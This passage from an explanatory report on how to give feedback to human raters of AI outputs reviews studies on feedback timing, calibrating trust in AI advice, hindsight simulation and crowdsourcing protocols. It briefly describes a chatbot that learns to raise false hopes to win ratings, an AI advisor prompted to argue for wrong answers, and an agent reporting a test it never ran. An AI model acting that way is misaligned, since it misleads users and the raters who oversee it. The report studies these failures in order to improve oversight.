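The groups were about equally confident on average (4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without), but without feedback, accuracy fell as confidence rose, and people who rated their confidence 7 were right less than half the time. With feedback, people who chose 7 did much better, although the link between confidence and accuracy across the whole scale was not statistically significant.

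Much of this comes from a mistaken belief that the more readable text is the human one. Participants tended to assume this, yet they found the AI's text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, so someone who applies the rule firmly will be confident and usually wrong. Several people without feedback were wrong on most of their pairs, probably because they stuck to this rule. Nobody in the feedback group was wrong that often. Similarly, a rater who takes a long list of citations as proof of careful work may keep that belief for months if nobody corrects it.

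Spotting AI text is a much narrower task than judging an AI's behaviour, and every pair in this study had a definite right answer. The researchers also didn't test anyone after the feedback stopped, so the gain may have faded. Because the other group saw their results only after the task, the study can't show whether feedback at the end of one batch would have improved the next.

Martynov, Garimella and West (2020) found a similar result in *Human biases in body measurement estimation*, where crowd workers guessed people's weight and height from photographs. When workers saw the true figures after each guess, the average error of a single weight guess fell from 11.4 kg to 10.4 kg and kept shrinking with practice. Workers without feedback did not improve.

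Averaging everyone's weight guesses for a photo cut the error more than feedback did, from 11.4 kg to about 8.8 kg. So if a developer can collect many ratings per item, extra raters may be a better use of money than feedback. But usually only one person reads a long agent transcript, and then that person's skill matters far more.

### What one outcome changes

Raters increasingly work with AI checkers, so they need to learn when to believe them. Li and Steyvers (2026) studied this in *Learning to Trust*, in which 200 people each did 50 rounds of a task. In each round, they watched coloured dots move for a second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants learned immediately whether they had judged correctly,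 and earned a cent each time they had.

The AI was right half the time for everyone, but Li and Steyvers varied what its confidence meant. Each participant saw one of four versions:

| What the AI's stated confidence meant | Accuracy in rounds 1–10 | Accuracy in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate: usually right when above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident: usually right only when above 75% | 55% | 87% |
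| Underconfident: usually right when above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: usually right when below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People coped well with an overconfident or underconfident AI. With the overconfident AI, the share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. The reversed version was much harder. Li and Steyvers classed 44% of its participants as non-learners because they got no more than 60% of their judgements right in the last 20 rounds. In each of the other versions, less than 15% were non-learners.

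To explain these results, Li and Steyvers fitted a model of how a person turns the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own belief that the AI is right, v:

log( v / (1 − v) ) = b + w × log( c / (1 − c) )

Both sides are in log-odds, which are 0 at a probability of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Baseline trust, b, is how much the person believes the AI regardless of its stated confidence, and w is how strongly the person responds to that confidence. A person with a negative w trusts the AI less when it is more confident, which is the right response in the reversed version.

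After each round, the person compares the outcome with what they expected. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is g − v, and the person adjusts both numbers by it:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + α × (g − v) × log( c / (1 − c) )

The learning rate α sets how much one outcome counts. Li and Steyvers estimated separate rates for b and w, and for rounds when the AI was right and rounds when it was wrong.

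Suppose a person starts with b = 0.6 and w = 0.69, roughly the average starting point in the study, and the AI states 90% confidence. The log-odds of trust are 0.6 + 0.69 × 2.2, or about 2.1, so v is 0.89. The AI is wrong, so the prediction error is −0.89. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18 for both numbers, b falls to 0.44 and w to 0.34. The next time the AI states 90% confidence, the person's trust is about 0.76. It falls to 0.59 after a second confident mistake and 0.44 after a third, at which point the person leans towards disbelieving the AI.

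Surprising outcomes produce the largest changes. If the AI had been right in the first of these rounds, the prediction error would have been 0.11, about an eighth as large. The weight w also changes more when the stated confidence is further from 50%. At exactly 50% the log-odds are 0, so the outcome changes baseline trust but not how the person interprets confidence. Raters should therefore learn most from feedback on items where they were sure but wrong.

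In the model, the non-learners began with much the same beliefs as people who learned the reversed version, but their learning rate for w after the AI's mistakes was 0.015 rather than 0.50. Their w ended at almost exactly zero, which means they had stopped using the AI's confidence without learning that it was reversed. Everyone got the same immediate feedback, so giving feedback quickly isn't enough on its own when the lesson contradicts a strong expectation.

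### Late, partial and missing outcomes

In this model, a person needs the outcome, their expectation and the signal behind that expectation to update their trust. If the outcome comes after 20 items, they judge all 20 with the same mistaken trust. By then they may have forgotten how sure the AI was about each one, in which case they can lower their general trust in the AI but can't learn which of its statements to doubt. Li and Steyvers expected delayed or missing outcomes to make learning harder, but they didn't test this.

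A team can reduce the harm of delayed feedback by saving what the rater would otherwise forget. If the rater records a confidence level and a one-line reason with each rating, the feedback can show both next to the original output. A rater who reads "90% sure, the citation looked genuine" beside a note that the cited case doesn't exist can still work out what went wrong.

Raters learn proportionally more slowly when outcomes are missing. Participants in the dot experiment got 50 outcomes in about nine minutes. A rater who learns the outcome of one rating in ten would have to rate 500 items to get 50 outcomes. At 8 to 12 minutes per long agent transcript, that would take 67 to 100 hours.

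Partial feedback can also be lopsided. If experts recheck only the outputs a rater flagged, a rater who trusts fluent answers too much never learns about the bad ones they passed, so the habit goes uncorrected. The only mistakes the rater hears about are false alarms, which encourages even fewer flags. As with an AI critic, the remedy is for experts to review some of the passed outputs too.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on what happens when people don't find out whether answers were right. In four experiments, people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, some people had an AI that always argued for the right answer and others had one that never did. With feedback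 after each conversation, people went on to adopt the always-right AI's answer 67% of the time and the always-wrong AI's answer 21% of the time. Without feedback, they adopted the always-right AI's answer 38% of the time and the always-wrong AI's answer 48% of the time, and the researchers found no sign that people had learned which AI to trust.

Even with feedback, students learned to resist the AI only where they felt knowledgeable. In the first conversation of the first experiment, which had 123 students, the always-wrong AI persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it. That fell to 35% in the fourth conversation, then rose to 61% in the fifth. Students had been very sure of their answers to the earlier questions but unsure about the fifth. Raters who get feedback only on easy items may likewise still defer to an AI critic on hard ones.

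Jones and colleagues point out that prompt, unambiguous answers are probably the exception outside the laboratory. The results of financial or career advice take months to appear. Some questions, such as disputes about history or politics, never get a decisive answer. Other outcomes have many causes, so a failure may not be the adviser's fault.

A team that treats the results of business advice as reference answers will mislead its raters. Suppose, using invented figures, that sound advice works out 70% of the time, poor advice works out 50% of the time, and raters see equal amounts of each. Three of every eight pieces of advice that fail would then be sound. A rater who approved those three was right, and telling the rater that the advice failed would teach the wrong lesson. These results are useful only when a team has many similar cases to compare or an expert can establish why the plan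 failed.

### Judging with simulated hindsight

Simulating the outcome is one way to avoid waiting for it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that a person who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out. The AI can influence that prediction by making the future sound good, so training on such ratings rewards it for raising false hopes. Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows the judge a plausible consequence before asking for a rating.

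They tested this with chatbots that help people shop, choose restaurants and pick online courses. In the shopping version, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see each product's features, so the customer has to ask. In ordinary training, the judge compares two conversations as soon as they end. In the hindsight version, the judge compares them only after the customer has decided what to buy and the simulation has revealed whether the purchase meets the requirement.

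A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, replaced human judges in training. It played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied 11,000 comparisons for each setting. The researchers compared its choices with those of human participants in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each, and its choices matched the majority's every time. Ten scenarios is a small check, and the participants were judging which shop gave better service, where a bad chatbot may be easy to spot.

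The simulator must not have access to the conversation it is evaluating, because a chatbot's false claim about 8K resolution could then affect the simulated outcome. If the simulator uses only the product's real features, its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, and the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate judgements and the other on hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product. The measure of real benefit is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

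| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have thought the two chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, that rating had no significant relationship with real benefit. Better raters would not have fixed this, because when the conversation ended, nobody had the information they needed.

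Simulated outcomes can miss a chatbot's mistakes. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended one at $950 and did not mention another with adjustable racks at $770. The customer got adjustable racks, so the simulated outcome did not reveal the omission. A team that uses simulated outcomes should therefore also show the judge what would have happened if the customer had chosen the alternatives.

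The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues show that if each step counts γ times as much as the one before, judging after N steps can misstate the difference between two assistants by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where R is the gap between the best and worst result at any one step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the largest possible difference is 10. The error can be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps, but is at most 0.4 after 30. Advice that looks fine for weeks and then fails needs a long simulation, and long simulations are the hardest to get right. Liang and colleagues note that long chains of cause and effect may need more than a simple simulated outcome.

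Hindsight improved participants' judgements, but each participant saw only one scenario, so the study can't show whether learning the outcome of one conversation makes a person better at judging the next. A team could test this by asking raters for a rating, showing them the simulated outcome and asking again. For an agent that changes files or runs code, the team can often carry out the actions in a copy of the environment and show the rater what broke, which is better than simulating the outcome.

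### Does instant feedback make people dependent on it?

One objection to instant feedback is that raters may come to rely on it. If the right answer always appears a second later, they have less reason to check their own work, and they may do well while the answers keep coming but badly once the answers stop. The feedback would then fail to prepare them for real work, where most outputs have no reference answer.

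Some of the evidence supports the worry. In the study by Martynov and colleagues, feedback on one photo helped most when the next showed someone of the same sex and similar size. Part of the gain may therefore have come from slightly adjusting the last correct answer, which works only while people keep receiving answers.

Quick reactions to feedback are also a poor sign of lasting skill. Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, studied 4,210 comments that surgeons made to trainees during operations. Trainees more often changed what they were doing immediately after comments that a language model rated as more timely (rate ratio 1.24). They did so less often after comments that invited reflection (0.72), although those comments are meant to build understanding for later. Trainees who made immediate changes may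 only have been doing as they were told. These are correlations, and the two human raters who checked the scoring agreed only moderately on which comments were timely.

*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against the worry. The researchers trained people to spot AI-generated faces, using a video of up to five minutes and five or ten practice questions, each followed by an explanation of the right answer. Participants then took a test. Five months later, 342 of the original 524 took it again without seeing the training material. None of the 20 comparisons between the two tests showed a significant decline. The comparisons covered different image generators, kinds of training and question formats, and average changes ranged from a fall of 7.3 percentage points to a rise of 6.4.

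The retest used the same images as the first test, although accuracy on a set of new images was similar. The people who came back may have been the more interested ones. A few practice questions are hardly enough to make anyone dependent on feedback. So a short course with immediate explanations can have lasting effects, but we don't know what happens to raters who get instant feedback for months and then lose it.

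Teams can guard against dependence on feedback by reducing it gradually. A new rater gets feedback on every practice item, then on a random part of the work, without knowing in advance which items will get it. The rater always commits to a rating and a confidence level before seeing any feedback. If accuracy holds up on the items without feedback, the rater is not relying on it, but if accuracy falls, the team has reduced feedback too soon.

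### Instant, end-of-batch or weekly feedback

How long to wait depends on how soon a trustworthy answer exists, and on whether the team is training the rater or using the ratings to measure a model. These timings suit the main rating jobs apart from red teaming, where people see at once whether an attack worked:

| Rating job | When to give feedback | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Checking dates, quotations, calculations or short programs | At once | The answer key or test exists before the rater starts |
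| Flagging breaches of written rules | At once in training, at the end of the batch in live work | New raters need to learn the rules, while a correction mid-batch can change how readily an experienced rater flags the remaining items |
| Choosing the better of two answers when one contains a known error | End of the batch | The rater's standard stays steady while the team compares models |
| Reading long agent transcripts | At once for planted cases used in training, weekly for real ones | Experts need days to settle disputes about real transcripts |
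| Judging advice whose results take months | A simulated outcome at once, the real one if it arrives | Raters otherwise hear nothing while the work is fresh |

Instant feedback is easiest to build where software can check a rating against an answer key. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes a tool for people who draw boxes around objects, such as faces, in images. Some of the images are test items, known as visible gold. As soon as workers submit one, they learn that it was a test and see which objects they missed, which of their boxes matched nothing, and how accurate their other boxes were. They then know the answers and can pass them on, so a team that gives instant feedback on test items has to keep replacing them.

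A computer can also give instant feedback without an answer key. *LabelAId* (2024) predicts when people labelling accessibility obstacles on city streets have probably made a mistake, and warns them while they are still thinking about the task. Such a warning is only a guess, with the same risks as an AI critic's report. It should prompt the rater to check the label again and should not count as a mistake on their record.

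Feedback at the end of a batch suits ratings that a developer will use to compare models. Suppose a rater judges one model's answers in the morning and another's in the afternoon, and a midday correction makes the rater stricter. The second model will look worse even if its answers are equally good. Mixing the two models' answers in random order prevents this, as does holding corrections until the batch is complete. A batch also gives the team enough ratings to report a false alarm rate, which means little for a single item.

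Batches should be small, because errors accumulate while a rater waits for feedback. A rater who judges 30 answers a day and has picked up a bad habit will produce 150 affected ratings in a five-day week. With feedback after every 20 items, the rater can learn about the problem within a day.

Weekly feedback is best kept for items that take experts several days to settle. A study at IBM, described in the next section, gave feedback weekly. Spacing may also help people remember. In a computer simulation, *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) compared three practice sessions a week apart with the same practice in a single session, and spacing raised accuracy by a median of 1.6 points. That effect is small, and nobody has tested the model's assumptions about forgetting on people in this setting. Weekly feedback is too slow for a rater who has misread a rule. That rater should hear the same day,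 and the full discussion of harder cases can follow.

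## What to tell raters, and who should tell them

Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks how much notice to give before moving out after three years. The chatbot answers "30 days", cites clause 14 and drafts a polite letter to the landlord. Clause 14 does allow 30 days, but its last sentence raises this to 60 for anyone who has lived there more than a year. A rater scores the answer 6 out of 7, while the reference score is 2. In this invented case, the team could send the rater any of three messages:

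1. "Wrong. The reference score is 2."
2. "Wrong, because clause 14 requires 60 days from a tenant who has stayed more than a year, and this one has stayed three."
3. "Wrong, and here is the check that would have caught it: when an answer cites a clause, read the clause to the end and look for exceptions that fit the user."

The first message is outcome feedback, which tells a rater only whether a rating was right. The other two are explanatory feedback, which adds the reason or what to look for next time.

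After the first message, the rater has to guess what went wrong, and might conclude that the letter was too long, that the chatbot is bad at law, or that the team likes low scores. In the dot experiment in the previous section, outcomes alone were enough for most people because only one clue mattered, the AI's stated confidence. A chatbot's answer has dozens of features, and a rater told only "wrong" can't tell which of them mattered, so the rater may start scoring everything lower.

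With the second message, the rater can open the lease and confirm the mistake in a minute, but the lesson covers only this lease. The third message also applies to insurance policies, refund terms and the permissions of an AI agent, but a rater who hasn't seen the actual mistake may not believe that the check was necessary. It makes sense to send the reason and the check together.

The check takes the most work to write, because someone has to decide what an ordinary rater could have done in the time allowed. Sometimes the rater could have done nothing, for example because they never saw the lease.

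Explanations for raters' mistakes can be written in advance. *CoRefi* (Bornstein, Cattan and Dagan, 2020) describes a tool for marking which phrases in a set of news articles refer to the same thing, such as "shooting" in one article and "shot" in another when both refer to one event. New workers practise on a sample text. When they make a mistake, a prepared message guides them to the right decision, and they can't continue until they make that decision.

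This practice and a tour of the tool took 11 minutes on average. The researchers then spent another 30 to 40 minutes giving each worker individual feedback, so the prepared messages did not replace personal attention. The five workers later scored between 83 and 91 out of 100 against expert references. These scores are encouraging, but the workers had already been selected for their ability in an earlier project, and there was no comparison group trained without the messages.

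The method suits planted flaws particularly well because whoever plants a flaw already knows what it is and how a rater could find it, and can write the explanation at the same time.

### A randomised comparison of experts and crowd workers

Experts' time is expensive, so teams want to know whether other raters can give feedback just as well. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) compared feedback from the two groups in a randomised trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker read a passage and wrote two multiple-choice questions about it, with wrong options that would tempt a careless reader, so the task differed from judging AI answers.

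The researchers randomly assigned workers to four protocols. Workers in the baseline group only wrote questions. A second group also wrote one to three sentences explaining the reasoning behind each question and what made it hard, to encourage them to assess their own work. The third and fourth groups took a tutorial, then wrote questions in three small rounds, receiving grades and feedback after each, before the final round.

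In the third group, three experts graded at least four questions per worker in each round. They judged whether each question was clear and answerable, how closely someone had to read to answer it, how creative it was, and whether the wrong options were tempting. The fourth group started the same way, but after the first round the researchers promoted the best 20% of workers to graders. Five of them scored every question in the next two rounds.

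The feedback message compared a worker's difficulty and creativity scores with the average. It gave the share of their questions that had tempting wrong options and the share that were ambiguous, with examples of the ambiguous ones, and listed their best and worst questions. As in the lease example, this is more than "wrong" but less than a full explanation, since workers had to figure out for themselves what was bad about their worst question.

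Nangia and colleagues wanted questions that people could answer and AI models could not, so they measured the gap between the two. These are the results for questions on which the people who checked them agreed unanimously. RoBERTa and UnifiedQA are language models of the time, far weaker than today's, so the gaps are useful only for comparing the protocols:

| Protocol | People's accuracy | Gap to RoBERTa (points) | Gap to UnifiedQA (points) | Cost per question |
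|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.1% | 7.0 | 2.9 | $1.75 |
| Self-written justifications | 98.7% | 5.5 | 2.9 | $2.00 |
| Feedback from crowd workers | 98.6% | 9.7 | 1.4 | $5.00 |
| Feedback from experts | 99.3% | 13.9 | 6.7 | $3.76 |

Expert feedback roughly doubled the baseline gap for both models. Crowd feedback increased it for one model and reduced it for the other. Crowd feedback also cost more, because the researchers had to pay the graders.

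The advantage of expert feedback is less clear outside these unanimous questions. When the researchers included questions on which people disagreed, the gap between people and UnifiedQA was 3.0 points with expert feedback and 3.3 at baseline. People agreed unanimously on only 58% of the sampled questions from the expert group, compared with 71% at baseline, so some of the expert group's questions were probably ambiguous as well as hard.

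Crowd graders agreed with each other much less than experts did, scoring 0.33 against the experts' 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging five grades should cancel out much of the random disagreement, so the crowd graders may also have shared mistaken ideas about what makes a question hard. In the crowd group, the biggest rise in difficulty came between the first and second rounds, the only time experts did the grading.

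The self-written justifications failed for the more mundane reason that many were copied. In a sample of 100, about 48 were copies or near copies of others, and most of those were empty remarks such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". The rest were generally much better and referred to specific options and passages. Likewise, if nobody reads the one-line reasons that the previous section suggested raters record with each rating, many raters will paste the same one every time.

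### Did the writers learn, or did the weak ones leave?

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from feedback, because the researchers also cut the lowest-ranked workers, which they didn't do in the baseline group. Only the top 60% of the 150 workers who finished the tutorial went on to the writing rounds. The researchers then dropped the bottom 20% after each round, and 20% of the original 150 reached the final round.

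Removing weaker writers can raise average quality even if no one improves. If five writers' questions deserve 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 points, the average is 70. Keeping only the best two raises it to 85, and a feedback message sent in the meantime would appear to have worked.

The crowd group doesn't settle the matter, even though it had the same schedule of cuts, because poor grades lead a team to keep the wrong people as well as to give poor feedback. The workers who stayed also got a bonus after each round, which may have motivated them regardless of what the message contained.

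A team could separate the effect of selection from that of learning by sending the full message to a random half of the workers who pass each round and telling the other half only that they passed. If most of the improvement comes from selection, the team would do better to spend its money on a good entrance test than on feedback. If the workers learn from the feedback, the team can improve the raters it already has, which is the only option when few people are qualified, as with cancer specialists or security researchers.

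The whole package may still be worth the cost for a team that only wants good work. Grading took about 30 minutes of expert time per worker per round, or 20 hours a round for 40 workers. The $3.76 per question includes pay during training but not the experts' time; including that time raises it to $4.23. After training, each question cost $1.75, the same as at baseline. If the same writers had produced ten times as many questions, their pay during training would have added only about 20 cents to each.

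Feedback may help raters of AI answers less than it helps question writers, because a question writer can study and imitate a good example, whereas a rater has to recognise problems in an answer that someone else wrote. But it may help raters more, because many ratings have a definite right answer, and a grader can explain a mistake more easily than why a question lacks creativity.

### Rules for everyone, or a conversation with each rater

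A cheaper alternative is for experts to review the whole group's work and write new rules to prevent common faults. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested this with workers who read a text and wrote one statement that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Datasets of this kind often contain giveaways. For instance, if writers tend to put "never" in the incorrect statements, a model can learn to label statements by that word without using the text.

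The researchers divided 121 workers into three groups with similar entry-test scores, and 99 took part over five week-long rounds. One group got no expert help. For the second, linguists studied each week's statements, banned words that gave away the answer and offered small bonuses for optional challenges, such as using none of the main words in the text. The third group got the same rules and could also chat with the linguists on Slack.

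The rules made the statements harder. Over the five rounds, the accuracy of a model trained on other data rose from 84% to 87% on the first group's statements, so these became easier. Accuracy started and ended at 82% for the group with rules, and fell from 86% to 84% for the group with rules and chat. The researchers disqualified only eight workers, so dropping the weakest workers explains much less here than in the study by Nangia and colleagues.

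Chat took 8 to 10 hours of expert time a week on top of the 10 to 12 hours that the rules required, and brought no measurable benefit. At $40 an hour for expert time, the rules raised the cost per statement by 31% over the baseline, and the rules with chat raised it by 59%. Workers with chat enjoyed the task about as much as those with the rules alone. Most of their questions were about whether a particular strategy "counted" as meeting a challenge. The number of people active in the chat fell from 23 in the first round to 16 in the fourth.

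However, the linguists could also give feedback to workers without chat. When fewer than half of a worker's challenge statements passed a check, the linguists wrote to explain the source of the errors, by email in one group and by direct message in the other. Because Parrish and colleagues compared two ways of reaching an expert, their result does not show that raters can do without one.

### Direct contact and an intermediary at IBM

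Some raters never hear directly from the people who set the task, because companies often hire raters through a vendor whose staff decide what to pass on. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups at IBM for about a year. Seven internal raters could message the researchers, join video calls and get immediate personal replies. Forty external raters worked for an outside company, whose representative met the researchers once a week, received their feedback in a batch and chose how to share it with the raters.

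The work was closer to AI rating than question writing is. Raters held conversations with a chatbot that looked up passages in a collection of documents and based its answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). After each answer, the rater marked which passages were relevant, searched for better ones and corrected the chatbot's text. The aim was to produce hard test conversations, so an answer that needed no correction suggested that the question was too easy.

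In a pilot, the two groups did similar work, and the researchers gave both the same criticism: the conversations were too easy. They then rewrote the instructions, added examples and built reminders into the software. The internal raters also had meetings and some feedback while they worked. These are the averages per conversation before and after:

| | External, pilot | Internal, pilot | External, after feedback | Internal, after feedback |
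|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Chatbot answers edited | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

After the feedback, the internal raters also made about twice as many searches per conversation (12.7 against 6.2). In the final review, reviewers accepted 87% of the internal group's conversations and 69% of the external group's.

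Much of the difference in the table comes from length, because the internal raters' conversations were nearly twice as long. The groups were closer per question. Internal raters edited 0.9 answers per question, with 2.3 different passages, and external raters edited 0.7, with 1.7. Both groups edited more than twice as many answers per question as in the pilot, so the external raters also improved a good deal, even though the criticism reached them second-hand.

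The acceptance rates are even harder to interpret. The vendor's own quality team had already rejected 309 of 800 external conversations, so if the reviewed ones were typical, only about 42% of the external group's original work passed both checks. The internal raters did the reviewing, and they may have preferred conversations like their own. They could also repair a conversation before accepting it. They accepted 72% of the conversations that a language model had written, a slightly higher share than they accepted from the external raters.

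The researchers also did not assign people to groups at random. They paid internal raters by the hour and external raters per accepted conversation, which rewards speed. Five of the seven internal raters had at least five years' experience in this kind of work, while 16 of the 24 external raters who answered a survey had less than three. Internal raters took 60 to 75 minutes per conversation and external raters 30 to 45. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not controlled. Direct contact may have taught the internal raters more, or experienced people with no reason to hurry may have done more thorough work.

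One finding from the survey is harder to attribute to pay. The researchers asked raters to put the steps of the job in order. The correct order is to write the question, fix the passages and then edit the answer, because the answer has to be based on the passages. All seven internal raters got this right, but three of ten external raters got it wrong, even though all ten had made more than 100 conversations each. One call with the researchers would probably have corrected the misunderstanding, but these raters had no way to have one.

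Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from contact with experts, while the IBM study seems to show a large one. The tasks were very different. Parrish and colleagues' workers could write three short statements in minutes, and their misunderstandings were simple enough to fix with a rule. The groups with less contact also differed. Parrish and colleagues' experts read the workers' statements every week and wrote to those who were going wrong, while IBM's researchers could not write to any external rater. A cautious reading is that raters need an expert to look at their work and tell them about specific mistakes, and that adding a chat channel helps little when the task is simple.

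### Reminders and comments in place of a conversation

When a team can't speak to its raters, it can build some of its feedback into the software. IBM's tool showed a hint when a rater forgot a label, relied on the same passages too often or left most of the chatbot's answers unedited. It also showed a checklist before the rater could submit the conversation.

Hints like these are easy to repeat, but they cover only what a program can count. When the internal raters reviewed the external raters' work, 74% of the conversations they rejected had at least one automatic comment (about too few edits, for example), but so did 60% of those they accepted, often after repairs. An automatic comment is therefore a reason to look again, but only weak evidence that the work is bad.

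In the survey, raters also scored how much quality would fall without each feature of the tool, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Internal raters gave the hints 4.3 and external raters gave them 2.9, the biggest difference for any feature. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that hints can stand in for direct feedback, yet the external raters, who had no direct feedback, valued them less. External raters were paid per conversation, so they may have seen the hints as a nuisance, or internal raters may have understood better why the hints mattered. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

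Comments from a reviewer can also show a rater what to change next time. In IBM's tool, the reviewer could attach a comment to a whole conversation or to one exchange. One internal rater explained a rejection by pointing out that the first three questions all asked about the same difference. On a long agent transcript, a reviewer could similarly attach a comment to step 14, noting that the agent reported a successful test that it never ran. With only a single score for the whole transcript, the rater would have to find that step alone. Rosenthal and colleagues consider such comments important, but they did not measure whether the comments improved raters' later work.

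Hints and comments don't let raters ask questions, and the answers are often useful to everyone. The internal raters told the researchers what confused them, and many of the same confusions appeared in the external raters' conversations. The researchers used this feedback to improve the written guidelines and video tutorials for the external raters, who never commented on the tutorials themselves. A team that has to work through a vendor can do the same by staying in direct contact with a few raters and using their questions to find problems in the instructions early.

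### Why feedback sometimes makes people worse

Telling people how they did often makes them do worse, but all this assumes it does no harm. *Feedback Interventions* summarises Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier experiments to make 607 comparisons between people who got information about their performance and people who did not. Feedback improved performance on average, but in more than a third of the comparisons the people who got it did worse.

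According to CEBMa, an organisation that promotes evidence-based management, the meta-analysis covers 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants. The average benefit is 0.41 standard deviations, so a typical person with feedback would do better than about 66% of people without it. Some of the negative results must be chance. If feedback helped by 0.41 standard deviations, an experiment with ten people in each group would still show harm about 18% of the time. But that is well short of the third of results that were negative, and larger experiments would show harm less often.

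Whether the feedback was positive or negative made no difference on average. The meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), suggests that the effect depends on where feedback directs a person's attention. People compare feedback with a goal or standard and try to close the gap, but they can attend to only a few gaps at once. Feedback may direct their attention to the details of the task, to how hard they are working on it, or to themselves, and it helps less the closer their attention moves to themselves.

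Kluger and DeNisi give two reasons why feedback that makes people think about themselves can hurt performance. Thinking about oneself takes mental effort away from the task, and it stirs up emotions that get in the way. Harsh criticism and praise both tend to have this effect, and feedback containing either worked less well than feedback without them. The harm is greatest on complex tasks. On simple ones, a little self-consciousness may even help, just as people do easy things better in front of an audience. As a result, people for whom a task is hard or new need feedback most but benefit least from the usual kind.

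Checking an AI's legal advice or reading a long agent transcript is a complex task, and many common forms of feedback focus on the rater. A rater who reads "Your accuracy is 71%, below the team average of 80%" is likely to think about their standing and whether they will keep the job. The message Nangia and colleagues sent also began with a comparison to the average, and the workers who received it knew that the bottom fifth would be dropped each round. The message then directed attention back to the task with examples of ambiguous questions. Nobody knows whether the workers would have done better with the examples alone.

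Kluger and DeNisi advise combining feedback with goals people already have, so that they compare their work with the goal rather than with other people. A team might ask raters to spend the week checking every cited clause against its source. On Friday a rater would read: "Six answers this week cited a clause that didn't support them. You caught four. Here are the other two, with the sentence that shows the problem." This gives the same result as a score of 67%, but it also gives the rater something to act on.

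The experiments cover very different activities, and Kluger and DeNisi admit that they don't know which features of a task make feedback help or hurt. Their theory is mainly about motivation, whereas telling a rater about a missed exception is mostly meant to teach. They mention that feedback has sometimes harmed the learning of judgement tasks, which is the kind of work raters do. They also found little support for a rule that more specific feedback is always better, so making an explanation more detailed may not make it more helpful. They advise people who introduce feedback to test whether it works.

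### Letting raters answer back

Raters sometimes know better than the person correcting them. In the lease example, the rater might reply, "Clause 2 treats a renewal as a new tenancy, and this tenant renewed in March, so 30 days is correct." If that's true, the reference is wrong, and without the reply the team would keep correcting raters who read the lease properly. Faulty references harm good raters most, so they have the most to gain from replying.

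In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole novels by summarising short sections, then summarising the summaries. Raters wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. As part of quality control, a second rater often gave detailed feedback on the first one's work, and the first could respond. Raters who worked from summaries written by other people could comment on those as well. Raters and researchers also messaged each other often on Slack.

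Wu and colleagues did not measure what the replies achieved, so the case for them rests on reasoning. A reply can expose a faulty reference or an unclear rule. When a rater has made a real mistake, the reply shows what they were thinking and therefore which explanation would help. Replies may also make corrections easier to accept, because a rater who can object has less reason to feel judged.

In the book project, raters got feedback from another rater rather than an expert, which seems to contradict the poor results of crowd graders in the trial by Nangia and colleagues. The subject of the feedback may explain the difference. The main criteria for summaries included coverage and accuracy, and a second rater who writes that the summary leaves out the murder can point to the page. The first rater can then check it and agree or object. There is much less to check in a claim that a question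 lacks creativity. Bornstein and colleagues also had good results with fellow workers. When their two best workers reviewed two others' work, scores rose from 73 to 78 or 80 in one case and from 76 to 80 or 84 in the other. However, there were only two reviewers, and they corrected the work without sending feedback to the people who had done it.

It therefore seems reasonable to let fellow raters comment on errors they can point to, and to leave matters of judgement to experts. An expert should settle disputes, preferably one who did not write the reference and who sees both arguments without knowing who made them. If the rater is right, the team should correct the reference and tell every rater who was marked wrong because of it.

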